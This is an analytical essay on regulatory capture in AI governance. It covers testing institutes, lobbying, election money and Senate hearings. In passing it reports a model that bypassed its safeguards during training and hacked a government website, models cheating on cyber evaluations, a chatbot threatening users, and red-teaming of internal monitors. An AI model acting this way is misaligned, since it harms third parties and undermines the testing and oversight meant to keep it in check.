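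The order set its threshold by computing power, at 10^26 operations for most models, until the Commerce Department could set something better. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that computing power is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that as training methods improve, a dangerous model may need less computation than the threshold. But a government can check a count of operations far more easily than a claim about what a model can do, so the cruder measure may leave officials less dependent on the developer than a sophisticated test that only the developer's engineers know how to run.

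SB 1047, a 2024 California bill to regulate frontier models that Governor Newsom vetoed, shows how much the definition of a covered model can matter. The version that the state Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained at that level in 2024. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly removed the performance test and required that training cost more than $100 million, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The Senate version would have covered powerful models that were cheap to train, while the Assembly version would have exempted them as computing prices fell. The Assembly version would also have made the developer's own reasonable estimate part of deciding whether the law applied to it.

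Companies can have even more authority over remedies. A safety case is a developer's structured argument that its system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) compares this approach with specific rules, which require the regulator to work out what adequate safety involves. Leaving that work to developers is efficient because they have more information, resources and expertise. But regulators who never do it may rely more on industry for information and "develop less independent expertise". Over time, this can make developers' arguments harder for regulators to check. Several recent laws build on developers' own safety frameworks and carry a similar risk.

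Policymakers can also rule out a remedy because they assume it is impossible. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said of calls to pause development, "I don't think it's going to happen", although two witnesses at the same hearing had signed such a call. Leach attributes views like this to the industry's portrayal of AI as inevitable.

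Some of Leach's examples are weaker than they look. An NVIDIA executive told the third hearing that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first, so Booker cannot have picked it up from that testimony. A better example is the claim that AI could help to cure cancer. Sam Altman of OpenAI said at the first hearing that AI might one day do this, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat. Leach can show that senators and executives used similar language, and sometimes that the executives used it first, but not what the senators believed beforehand.

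### How officials come to share an industry's outlook

Political theorists distinguish three kinds of power. The most visible is winning a decision, as when a company defeats a licensing bill on the floor. The second is agenda-setting, which is influence over which problems and options come up at all, as when a committee never schedules the bill. Steven Lukes added what became known as the third face of power, which is shaping what people take their own interests to be. For example, legislators may sincerely believe that licensing AI would be bad for the country, so nobody needs to lobby against it.

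*Regulatory capture's third face of power* (Li, 2023) uses this idea to explain regulatory capture, based on fieldwork on how digital trade rules were made. The officials Li studied began with no agenda for data and digital trade. Lobbyists joined the networks in which officials worked out policy and, in Li's account, stretched the idea of the public interest to include their companies' interests. The officials then consented without threats or bribes. Li treats the appearance of consensus as a hallmark of capture.

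Agreement between officials and developers is hard to interpret because people also agree when the evidence is good. Almost everyone in government agrees with the developers that AI should not help terrorists make pathogens, and nobody would call that capture. Even a consensus that industry has shaped can break when senior officials change their minds. Industry had shaped what US officials took for granted about digital trade, but in late 2023 Katherine Tai, the US trade representative, told the World Trade Organization that Washington no longer supported a proposal it had once led. The proposal would have spared technology companies many national rules on how they handle data. UW–Madison Sociology's *Research from Wendy Li Featured in New York Times Op-Ed* (2023) describes the reversal.

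In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), the legal scholar James Kwak described a closely related process, cultural capture, in which regulators adopt an industry's outlook without any bribe, donation or promise of a job. Kwak argued that before the 2008 crisis the financial sector had persuaded federal agencies that deregulation was good for the public. According to ProMarket's summary, regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, and status and social relationships also influence them.

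All of these could operate in AI. An evaluator at a government institute may have done a doctorate with people who now work at Anthropic, and may admire their research and see them at conferences. If one of them says that a test result is nothing to worry about, the evaluator has reasons to believe it besides the fact that this friend is usually right.

Kwak has acknowledged the lack of proof for cultural capture. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), a blog post, he wrote that it was hard to distinguish from "plain old ideology", meaning regulators acting on their own views of the world. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that regulatory decisions always have more causes than anyone can separate, and that data on social ties are hard to find. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a review of 39 studies, offers 33 behavioural indicators, such as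 signs of closeness and shared identity. Researchers could use these to compare an AI testing institute with, say, a medicines agency, but not to distinguish an evaluator who has absorbed the industry's view from one who already held it when they joined the institute.

### Do safety claims keep the rules voluntary?

Companies may also gain interpretive authority through their safety work. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 account of how the designers of file-sharing networks wrote software to reduce the burden of copyright law. Wu distinguished avoiding a law from changing it, which he saw mainly as a job for lobbyists. Yew and Judge argue that technical work can also change the law.

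Developers publish frameworks of if-then commitments, in which they promise to add certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain capability. These commitments are only as good as the tests, which companies describe as rigorous. OpenAI calls its evaluations "science-backed". When legislators propose binding rules, however, companies stress how young the science is. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that risk evaluation was "nascent" and asked for help developing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of SB 1047 that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and universities then join the research, which makes the tests look more credible and the voluntary commitments closer to sufficient. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to stop a larger one.

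The two claims about the science are compatible, because a test can be good enough to prompt extra precautions but too unreliable to justify a fine. Yew and Judge argue only that the safety measures can also serve to hold off regulation, not that they are ineffective. They do not show that any legislator abandoned a rule because of these measures. Their most concrete case is Google's request that the EU exclude open-source software from the AI Act. The final text partly does so, but many people with no stake in Google also wanted this.

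There is also evidence that developers do not always prefer voluntary standards. Altman asked the Senate for licensing. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff among the lead authors, wrote that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection. They proposed that developers register and report to regulators, and considered enforcement powers and licences. In August 2024, Amodei concluded that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs.

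Licences may suit large companies because small rivals struggle to get them, as a defender of Yew and Judge could reply. But if asking for rules and opposing them both count as evidence of the same strategy, nothing a company does could count against the claim. Their argument is stronger as a claim about what the rules contain. Voluntary frameworks and proposed licences both rely on tests for a few dangerous capabilities, and developers have much influence over what those tests are. On the narrower claim that companies steer governments away from binding rules, what a company does about a particular bill with penalties is better evidence than its general statements for or against regulation.

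### When public and private interests blur

Officials may come to treat what is good for AI companies as what is good for the public, without anyone having decided that the two are the same. This is easier when the same term covers both. "National competitiveness" can mean that a country's people are prosperous and secure, or that its leading companies are ahead of foreign ones. An official who confuses the two meanings may see a rule that costs OpenAI money as a threat to America's lead. The country may well benefit from strong developers, but it takes evidence to show whether a particular testing requirement would weaken them, and by how much. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that dismantling oversight makes a country safer by letting it dominate AI, and regards that belief as a fatal mistake.

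However, officials also have their own security concerns and sometimes act on them in ways that hurt the companies, as with the export controls that affected Anthropic in 2026.

The concern also arises because government and the companies draw on the same people. Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the first progress report of the British testing body, describes a team that included researchers from DeepMind and Microsoft, and an advisory board that included Paul Christiano, who had run a research team at OpenAI. But when its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the department had one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Eleven weeks later, the team had more than 50 years of such experience combined. The government could hardly have hired that expertise from anywhere else. Hogarth's background also did not make him a spokesman for the companies. That spring he had published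 a newspaper essay urging them to slow down, and the taskforce existed, in the report's words, to stop AI companies "marking their own homework".

Governments also buy from the companies they oversee. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, Britain's taskforce started with £100 million for AI infrastructure and public service procurement. Within five months, its job was to evaluate the risks of similar models. A health service that depends on a company's model has reason to hope the evaluators find nothing serious.

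Government buyers can also pressure companies, as the Pentagon did when it punished Anthropic for keeping its limits on autonomous weapons. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that a federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March 2026. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law.

None of this amounts to capture by Carpenter's standard, which requires anyone alleging capture to give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted intending to cause this shift.

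Britain's adoption of "frontier AI" meets only part of this test. The companies helped write one definition and published another, and at least some of them hoped to influence regulation. Whether policy moved away from the public interest depends on how one defines that interest. Stilgoe and others wanted the government to attend to policing, workers' rights, justice and the climate, and by that standard a summit on extreme risks was a diversion. But the taskforce had also moved from promoting the technology toward testing it for danger, which is hard to describe as favoring the industry.

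In the introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2013) also distinguish degrees of capture. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency. It is weak if industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than having none. Both definitions assume that a regulation already exists. U.S. federal law requires little of frontier AI developers, so the more relevant worry there is what Carpenter calls corrosive capture, in which industry uses its influence to weaken or prevent rules.

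### Who should write the rules

Chalfant (2026) asked three people about these issues for *Debatable*, a feature in the news outlet Semafor, in April 2026, days after Altman published a blueprint for regulating AI. Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises corporate influence on government, argued that companies exist to enrich their shareholders. He said the government should collect as much information from them as it can, but that they should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, a group affiliated with a pro-AI political fund, called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate the technology while keeping its builders at arm's length, and said that excluding them would lead to "ignorant policy".

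Hauser had not proposed excluding companies, and Leamer accepted that academics, government and voters should have a part. They disagree about whether companies can supply the information without also writing the rules. Hauser's position requires that officials can understand what a company knows and then draft the rules themselves. They can do this with a simple fact, such as how much computing power a model used. But when a company claims that a model is "below the threshold for serious biological risk", somebody has already decided what the threshold is, which tests bear on it and what "serious" means. An official who accepts the claim as information also accepts those decisions.

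Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security came closest to this problem. He blamed government's lack of expertise rather than the companies' influence, and said that governments "often don't know what questions to ask". He concluded that they must build up their own knowledge and work with industry in the meantime, though he thought that campaign money and the revolving door had damaged the trust this needs. His position is the most convincing of the three, but hiring more experts may not be enough if they all learned to think about AI in the same few places, because officials would then run the developers' tests more competently without asking whether they were the right tests.

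A government can also pay other people to devise different evaluations. In 2023 the British taskforce brought in the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to develop evaluations of AI's social effects, which the companies' frameworks largely left out. One of them, Divya Siddarth, also co-wrote the July paper that defined frontier AI.

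## Records of government capacity, lobbying and job moves

To check a developer's claims, a government needs staff who understand them, computers to run tests on, and a copy of the model. Budgets and annual reports show roughly how much of each it has, and lobbying returns show part of what developers spend trying to persuade it.

### Two testing bodies

In November 2026 CAISI, the American centre that tests frontier models, had $10 million a year and no permanent head, and was not publishing reports. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News put its allocation at about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, although most of the leading developers are American. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the centre received the same $10 million in fiscal 2026 as in each of the two years before. Over roughly the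 same period, the number of developers it had testing agreements with rose from two to five.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a slightly higher estimate of CAISI's 2026 funding, about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. By that estimate, the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. It also has more than three times the staff.

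Few people defend the American funding figure. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law, and the House science committee unanimously approved it with $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, and he offered an amendment to that effect but withdrew it. FedScoop reports that he explained this by saying nobody could yet know the right number, while Transformer's sources blame a House rule that keeps such bills under a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the committee that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", and OpenAI has also asked policymakers to spend more on it.

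A Republican sponsor, the committee's senior Democrat, the White House science office and a leading developer all favour more money, so industry opposition is a poor explanation for this shortage. OpenAI may have its own reasons for wanting a stronger centre, since a company could easily prefer one well-staffed federal tester to fifty sets of state rules.

The centre's leadership has been less stable than its budget. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, became director in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, he had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job. The White House forced him out after four days. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, replaced him. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that Fall resigned about three months later, leaving the head of NIST as acting director.

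Meanwhile, control of the centre was moving to the White House. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials in about April to help run it. By November the centre's officials were reporting informally to the White House. Some critics told the Associated Press that the administration might now alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry. Others thought being closer to the President could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

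The government has also restricted what the public can learn about the centre's work. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website that described the new testing agreements, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, Transformer reports. Within weeks, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish where possible, mainly because open findings help American researchers and warn businesses off insecure Chinese models (Budd, 2026). His letter barely mentions checking on American developers. In August Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked harder questions, calling on the Commerce Department to justify the removal of two directors, the missing documents and the blocked reports (Khanna, 2026).

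The halt was not quite complete. Britain's AI Security Institute lists on its website an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that it carried out with the American centre in the summer of 2026. The two bodies found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models at cyberattack.

The centre's findings on American models are harder to discover. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by British testers and none found by the American centre. The developers write those documents, so this does not prove that the centre found nothing.

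The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is much better funded, reporting a budget of £66 million a year. DSIT, its parent department, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, nearly two years of the institute's present budget.

The institute exists partly because of the companies. The Star traces it to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating, and that the pace "was surprising even to them". He accepted this, and then funded staff who could check the companies' later claims.

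### Testing by permission

Neither the American centre nor Britain's institute can require developers to hand over a model. The American centre depends on voluntary agreements, and no one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to heed its findings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's institute relies on developers' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation. In autumn 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers, an interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri say lasted 17 days.

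A British official confirmed the American request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic's earlier decision on Mythos 5.1 also affected countries other than Britain. The institute wrote in a letter cited by The Indian Express that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

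A developer that wants outside scrutiny can choose who provides it. On the day Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described British fears about the missing test, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to a different institute, one that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. Amodei and Altman have both promoted independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can also limit those firms' access or do without their evaluations altogether. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August that may have changed some of this, but it had not published the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

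Outsiders cannot easily check which models a government has seen. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Google's Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a site that reproduces parliamentary answers. Discretion may be a condition of access, but it also prevents Parliament from knowing whether a developer has stopped cooperating.

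Pre-release tests examine a model shortly before launch. Even with full access to the finished model, they do not cover the months of training or the period when only the company's own staff use it. At least one serious incident in 2026 happened during training, when, AFP reports, an OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. An evaluation in the week before release would have come too late, however good the testers.

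Both bodies see some of this hidden part. NIST says the American centre has evaluated unreleased models, and the British institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development methods. In July 2026 the institute published early lessons from attacking the monitoring systems that developers use internally. But developers still decide which unreleased models to show, and when.

The British institute found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only that an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Catching it requires reading every step the agent took, which takes more staff time than checking the booking.

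Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who write in a personal capacity, conclude that the institute should rely less on early access. It could help build a British industry of independent testers, write the requirements those firms must meet for government work, and spread Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes already use. They concede that this goes beyond the institute's current remit. Their plan would reduce developers' influence over how AI is measured, because more of the measurement would use tools and standards written by a public body, but it would not let outsiders see inside a training run.

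### Pay and computing power

Kratsios told the House committee that the people who can test frontier models would easily make more money in the private sector. Ordinary federal pay scales end just below $200,000 a year. The British institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, which is very high for the civil service. OpenAI and Anthropic have advertised research posts with base salaries above $300,000, plus shares that may be worth more than the salary.

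The institutes have still hired well. Transformer describes the American centre as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who also advised the British taskforce in 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with drawing leading specialists into government despite the pay. People evidently take these jobs for reasons other than money, such as influence or a belief that the work matters. Those reasons could weaken quickly at a centre that loses two directors in a few months and may not publish.

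Enthusiasm cannot easily make up for a shortage of computing power. The British institute has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which also serves the country's other researchers. The programme's best-known machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced chips, while xAI had about 200,000 in Memphis by 2025.

Testing a model takes far less computation than training one, so a government does not need to match xAI's computing power, though it does need more than one might expect. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a briefing in which the British institute advised reading any estimate of a model's cyber risk alongside the computing budget behind it, and warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If testers let a model work on a break-in for an hour, and a criminal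 gang later lets it work for a week, the testers will have underestimated the danger even if they made no mistake in the test. A poorly funded agency is therefore likely to underestimate risk, and so to agree with a developer who describes a model as safe.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

Organisations that lobby the US Congress or federal officials must report their spending every quarter. OpenAI reported $2.22 million for the first half of 2026, nearly double the figure for a year earlier, and Anthropic reported $3.53 million, nearly triple. These totals are from a Financial Times count cited in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Together they come to $5.75 million, while the centre that tests the companies' models had a regular budget of about $5 million for the same six months.

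Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between them, up 22 per cent on the previous quarter and nearly 60 per cent on the year before. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by a watchdog group, puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it from 2026. Nvidia sells the chips that the developers train on and lobbies on its own concerns, such as export controls, so the combined figure overstates the lobbying on frontier rules.

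These sums are small compared with what established technology companies spend. Meta, which also builds frontier models, spent more than $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than the total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia over 2024 and 2025. A good part of Meta's spending goes to lobbying on children's safety, privacy and competition law, and its filings do not list AI spending separately. Still, a frontier start-up that wants Congress's attention is competing with companies that have had large Washington offices for many years.

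The consumer group Public Citizen found that more than 3,400 people lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, over twice as many as in 2022. That number includes lobbyists for every kind of client, and many of those clients wanted something quite different from what OpenAI wanted.

In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, added up the EU lobbying costs that companies had declared. The total for the whole digital industry was €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta had the largest budget, at about €10 million. Companies estimate these costs themselves and do not break them down by law, so the declarations do not show how much they spent lobbying on the AI Act.

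American lobbying filings show how much a company spent, whom it hired, and which bills and subjects its lobbyists raised, but the company need not state which side it took. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the companies were asking for government support as much as they were resisting regulation. The filings also leave out grants to think tanks, most public relations work, and any conversation that begins when an official calls a company to ask how something works. The omission of these calls matters here because they are a likely place for officials to defer to companies.

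Lobbying spending can also rise in response to a threat of regulation. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harm, and in June 2026 the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model. Even a company that did not want to capture regulators would hire more lobbyists in those circumstances. Anthropic's spending tripled, which is good evidence that it had more at stake in Washington but weak evidence that it was getting the policies it wanted.

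### Election money

The lobbying totals look small beside political giving. Leading the Future, a fund that backs candidates who favour light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Build American AI, the group whose Nathan Leamer warned against "ignorant policy", belongs to the same network. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI regulated. That gift was more than five times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

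Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit called the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Anthropic's gift makes that an overstatement, though the larger fund is on the side he describes. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a decision-maker learns most from experts with opposite biases. Some of the best-informed parties now disagree on the broad question of whether to regulate, but they have much less reason to disagree about which tests a regulator should use.

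Researchers struggle to determine what election spending achieves. Funds tend to back candidates who would have won anyway, so a long list of victories proves little. The spending may have its largest effect on legislators it never targets. They may vote more cautiously after seeing a fund spend a few million dollars against a colleague, and no filing would record that effect.

### Who has worked for whom

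Most people who understand frontier models learned about them at the companies that build them, so the testing bodies recruit from those companies. At the British institute, the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the Prime Minister on AI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

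In Washington, Burns lost the directorship because of the same kind of background. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's antipathy toward the company. If so, the decision did little to guard against industry influence in general, and it removed someone who had given up shares to avoid a conflict of interest.

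Moves from government into industry raise different concerns. Matt Clifford, who represented the Prime Minister at the Bletchley summit, chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. In September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the government about its agreement to let Clifford stay at ARIA while taking a senior role at Anthropic. She asked what assessment the government had made, what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two organisations, and whether any conflict would ever be too large to manage by recusal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the testing institute to work with ARIA on ways of verifying what AI developers do. If Clifford remained, ARIA's chair would be working for a company whose conduct this research was meant to verify.

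A handful of prominent cases cannot show how often people move between government and industry, or how moving affects their decisions. Economists have better data from other fields, but their results are mixed. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about a quarter of their revenue when that senator left office, which suggests that clients were paying more for the connection than for expertise. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study led by Ed deHaan found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending clients against the commission had, on average, pursued their cases more aggressively, as a way to show prospective employers their ability.

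Either pattern could hold for AI. A model tester who wants a job at a developer has a reason to look for weaknesses that are hard to find, since developers pay for that skill. An official who writes policy has less to gain from challenging developers. Researchers could test this by comparing the findings of evaluators who later joined developers with those of their colleagues, but only if governments published the evaluations and named the people who worked on them.

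Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. For an office with one overstretched technology aide, a free expert is the kind of help that Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy. Many people in this network want tighter rules on the developers, so this is not simply industry influence. But an office may get both its outside expert and that expert's view of which dangers matter from the same donor.

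Some of the press has funding ties too. Transformer, which published an article arguing that the American centre needs more money and authority, discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

### Contracts and credits

The US government is also a customer of AI developers. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) finds significant growth in federal AI contracts. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each ceiling is 20 times the annual budget of the centre that tests these companies' models, although actual spending may be lower. Around the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for the first year, presumably expecting that agencies would find it hard to stop using them.

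The American government has shown that it can at least try to drop an AI supplier. After a dispute over autonomous weapons, Trump and the Defense Secretary set out a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools, Tom's Hardware reports. The government could punish one supplier because it had several to choose from. Punishing all of them at once, or adopting a rule they all opposed, would be much harder.

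In October 2026, British ministers announced a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The credits' face value is up to twice the government's funding, though they cost the developers less than that to provide. The same package included the extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests both companies' models.

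Nobody has shown that the gift will influence the testing, and a lab that tracks biological threats may well need the best models available. But once the lab's scientists have built their methods around two companies' models, they depend on those models, and a finding that one was unsafe would disrupt the government's own work.

### Who pays for independent research

A government without enough experts can turn to universities, as ministries do on most technical subjects, but many AI academics have ties to AI companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. It also cites a 2020 study by Abdalla and Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the computer science professors it examined had at some point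 worked for large technology companies or taken funding or awards from them. That study covered only a few elite universities and counted any past tie, however small, so it shows that such ties were common there but doesn't show how strong they were.

The more troubling example is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 paper by seventeen researchers, which argued that governments should hold far-reaching rules to a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had company ties that the paper did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. A note later added to the paper acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. A legislator who read the paper as the view of independent academics would have been partly mistaken. These ties have no bearing on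 whether the argument is right, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who makes it as part of one camp.

Casper and colleagues object mainly to the argument that regulators should act only on strong evidence. Companies hold much of that evidence and can decide what to release, so a regulator who must wait for it gives them some control over when it may act. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in early 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first rules to be ones that produce information, such as duties to document and report. These rules cost money and can be badly designed, but they cost much less than a ban or a licence, and legislators can repeal them if they turn up nothing.

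In 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, joined other members of Congress in an open letter opposing California's SB 1047. The letter argued that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. FedScoop reports that two years later Lofgren was ready to vote for $100 million that would have let the federal testing centre look for such evidence.

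## What companies tell officials in hearings, written comments and the press

Lobbying disclosures leave out most of what companies tell officials, but some of it is public elsewhere. Congress publishes hearing transcripts, agencies post the letters they receive about proposed rules, and journalists report what executives want. Researchers have studied samples of all three to learn who speaks, what evidence they offer and whether officials repeat it.

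### Who got to testify

Leach analysed six Senate hearings, all held while Democrats had the majority, at which 21 people gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly representing the technology industry, and in one place counts ten of sixteen witnesses as industry representatives. But Leach's list has 21 names, with only eight classed simply as tech industry.

Another five had a mixed or past connection to the industry. They included Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI's technical staff. All five have publicly criticised how companies develop AI, so counting them as industry voices would group critics with the companies. The remaining eight were four academics, three representatives of news and broadcasting companies, and New Hampshire's secretary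 of state.

Companies were better represented when the subject was how to regulate AI in general, as it was in the first three hearings. Five of the nine witnesses at those hearings were executives, from OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, NVIDIA and Microsoft, and the other four were academics. None of the nine came from a union, a consumer group or a civil rights organisation. The later hearings covered journalism, election deepfakes and the accounts of former insiders. The companies invited to the journalism hearing were publishers and broadcasters, which were in dispute with AI developers over copyright.

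Only three of the 21 witnesses worked for frontier developers, even counting Microsoft. But they were the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and the president of Microsoft, and they appeared at the hearings where senators were first deciding what AI regulation might mean.

### What the witnesses made seem natural

Leach searched the testimony for passages, usually about three lines long, that expressed a general view of AI, and grouped them by theme. Three accounts recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that the success of American AI companies serves American values. Leach calls the last one AI nationalism.

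The idea that AI is inevitable can rule out even measures smaller than the pause Senator Blumenthal dismissed. At the first hearing, Sam Altman presented OpenAI's choice as either releasing its technology gradually, so that institutions could adjust, or building something very powerful in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach calls this a false dichotomy because it leaves out the option of not building the system. A senator who accepts Altman's framing will discuss when and under what conditions to release models, but not whether a company should be allowed to train a particular model.

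AI nationalism favours rules for specific uses of AI over rules for the technology itself. Rijul Gupta, who ran a company called DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for use-specific rules, which she called "precision regulation". These rules fall mostly on whoever uses a system, such as an employer screening job applicants, and much less on the company that trained the model. They would also do little about a model that can help somebody break into a computer network, because criminals do not report how they use AI.

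However, Altman, testifying beside Montgomery, asked for licences on the most powerful models. Licensing regulates the technology, which IBM wanted Congress to avoid, so the two companies gave senators incompatible proposals. Neither proposal would have stopped the companies from building more powerful models, which supports Leach's argument about inevitability.

Leach also sees a contradiction in the industry's case, since witnesses described AI as unstoppable but so fragile that anything beyond light rules would stall it. Both claims can be true, because AI may be unstoppable worldwide while strict rules in one country make that country's companies lose their lead. The industry's argument then depends on how close foreign rivals are and how much a given rule would slow American firms. Senators can ask witnesses for evidence on both.

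It is harder to show that these accounts came from the companies. The most extravagant claim about benefits came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had also signed the pause letter. Russell valued artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, at $14 quadrillion or more, and called that sum "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Leach treats the figure as an example of inflated promises, but it can be read at least as easily as a warning about why companies will not stop on their own. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party, but an American senator could easily have reached that view without a technology executive suggesting it.

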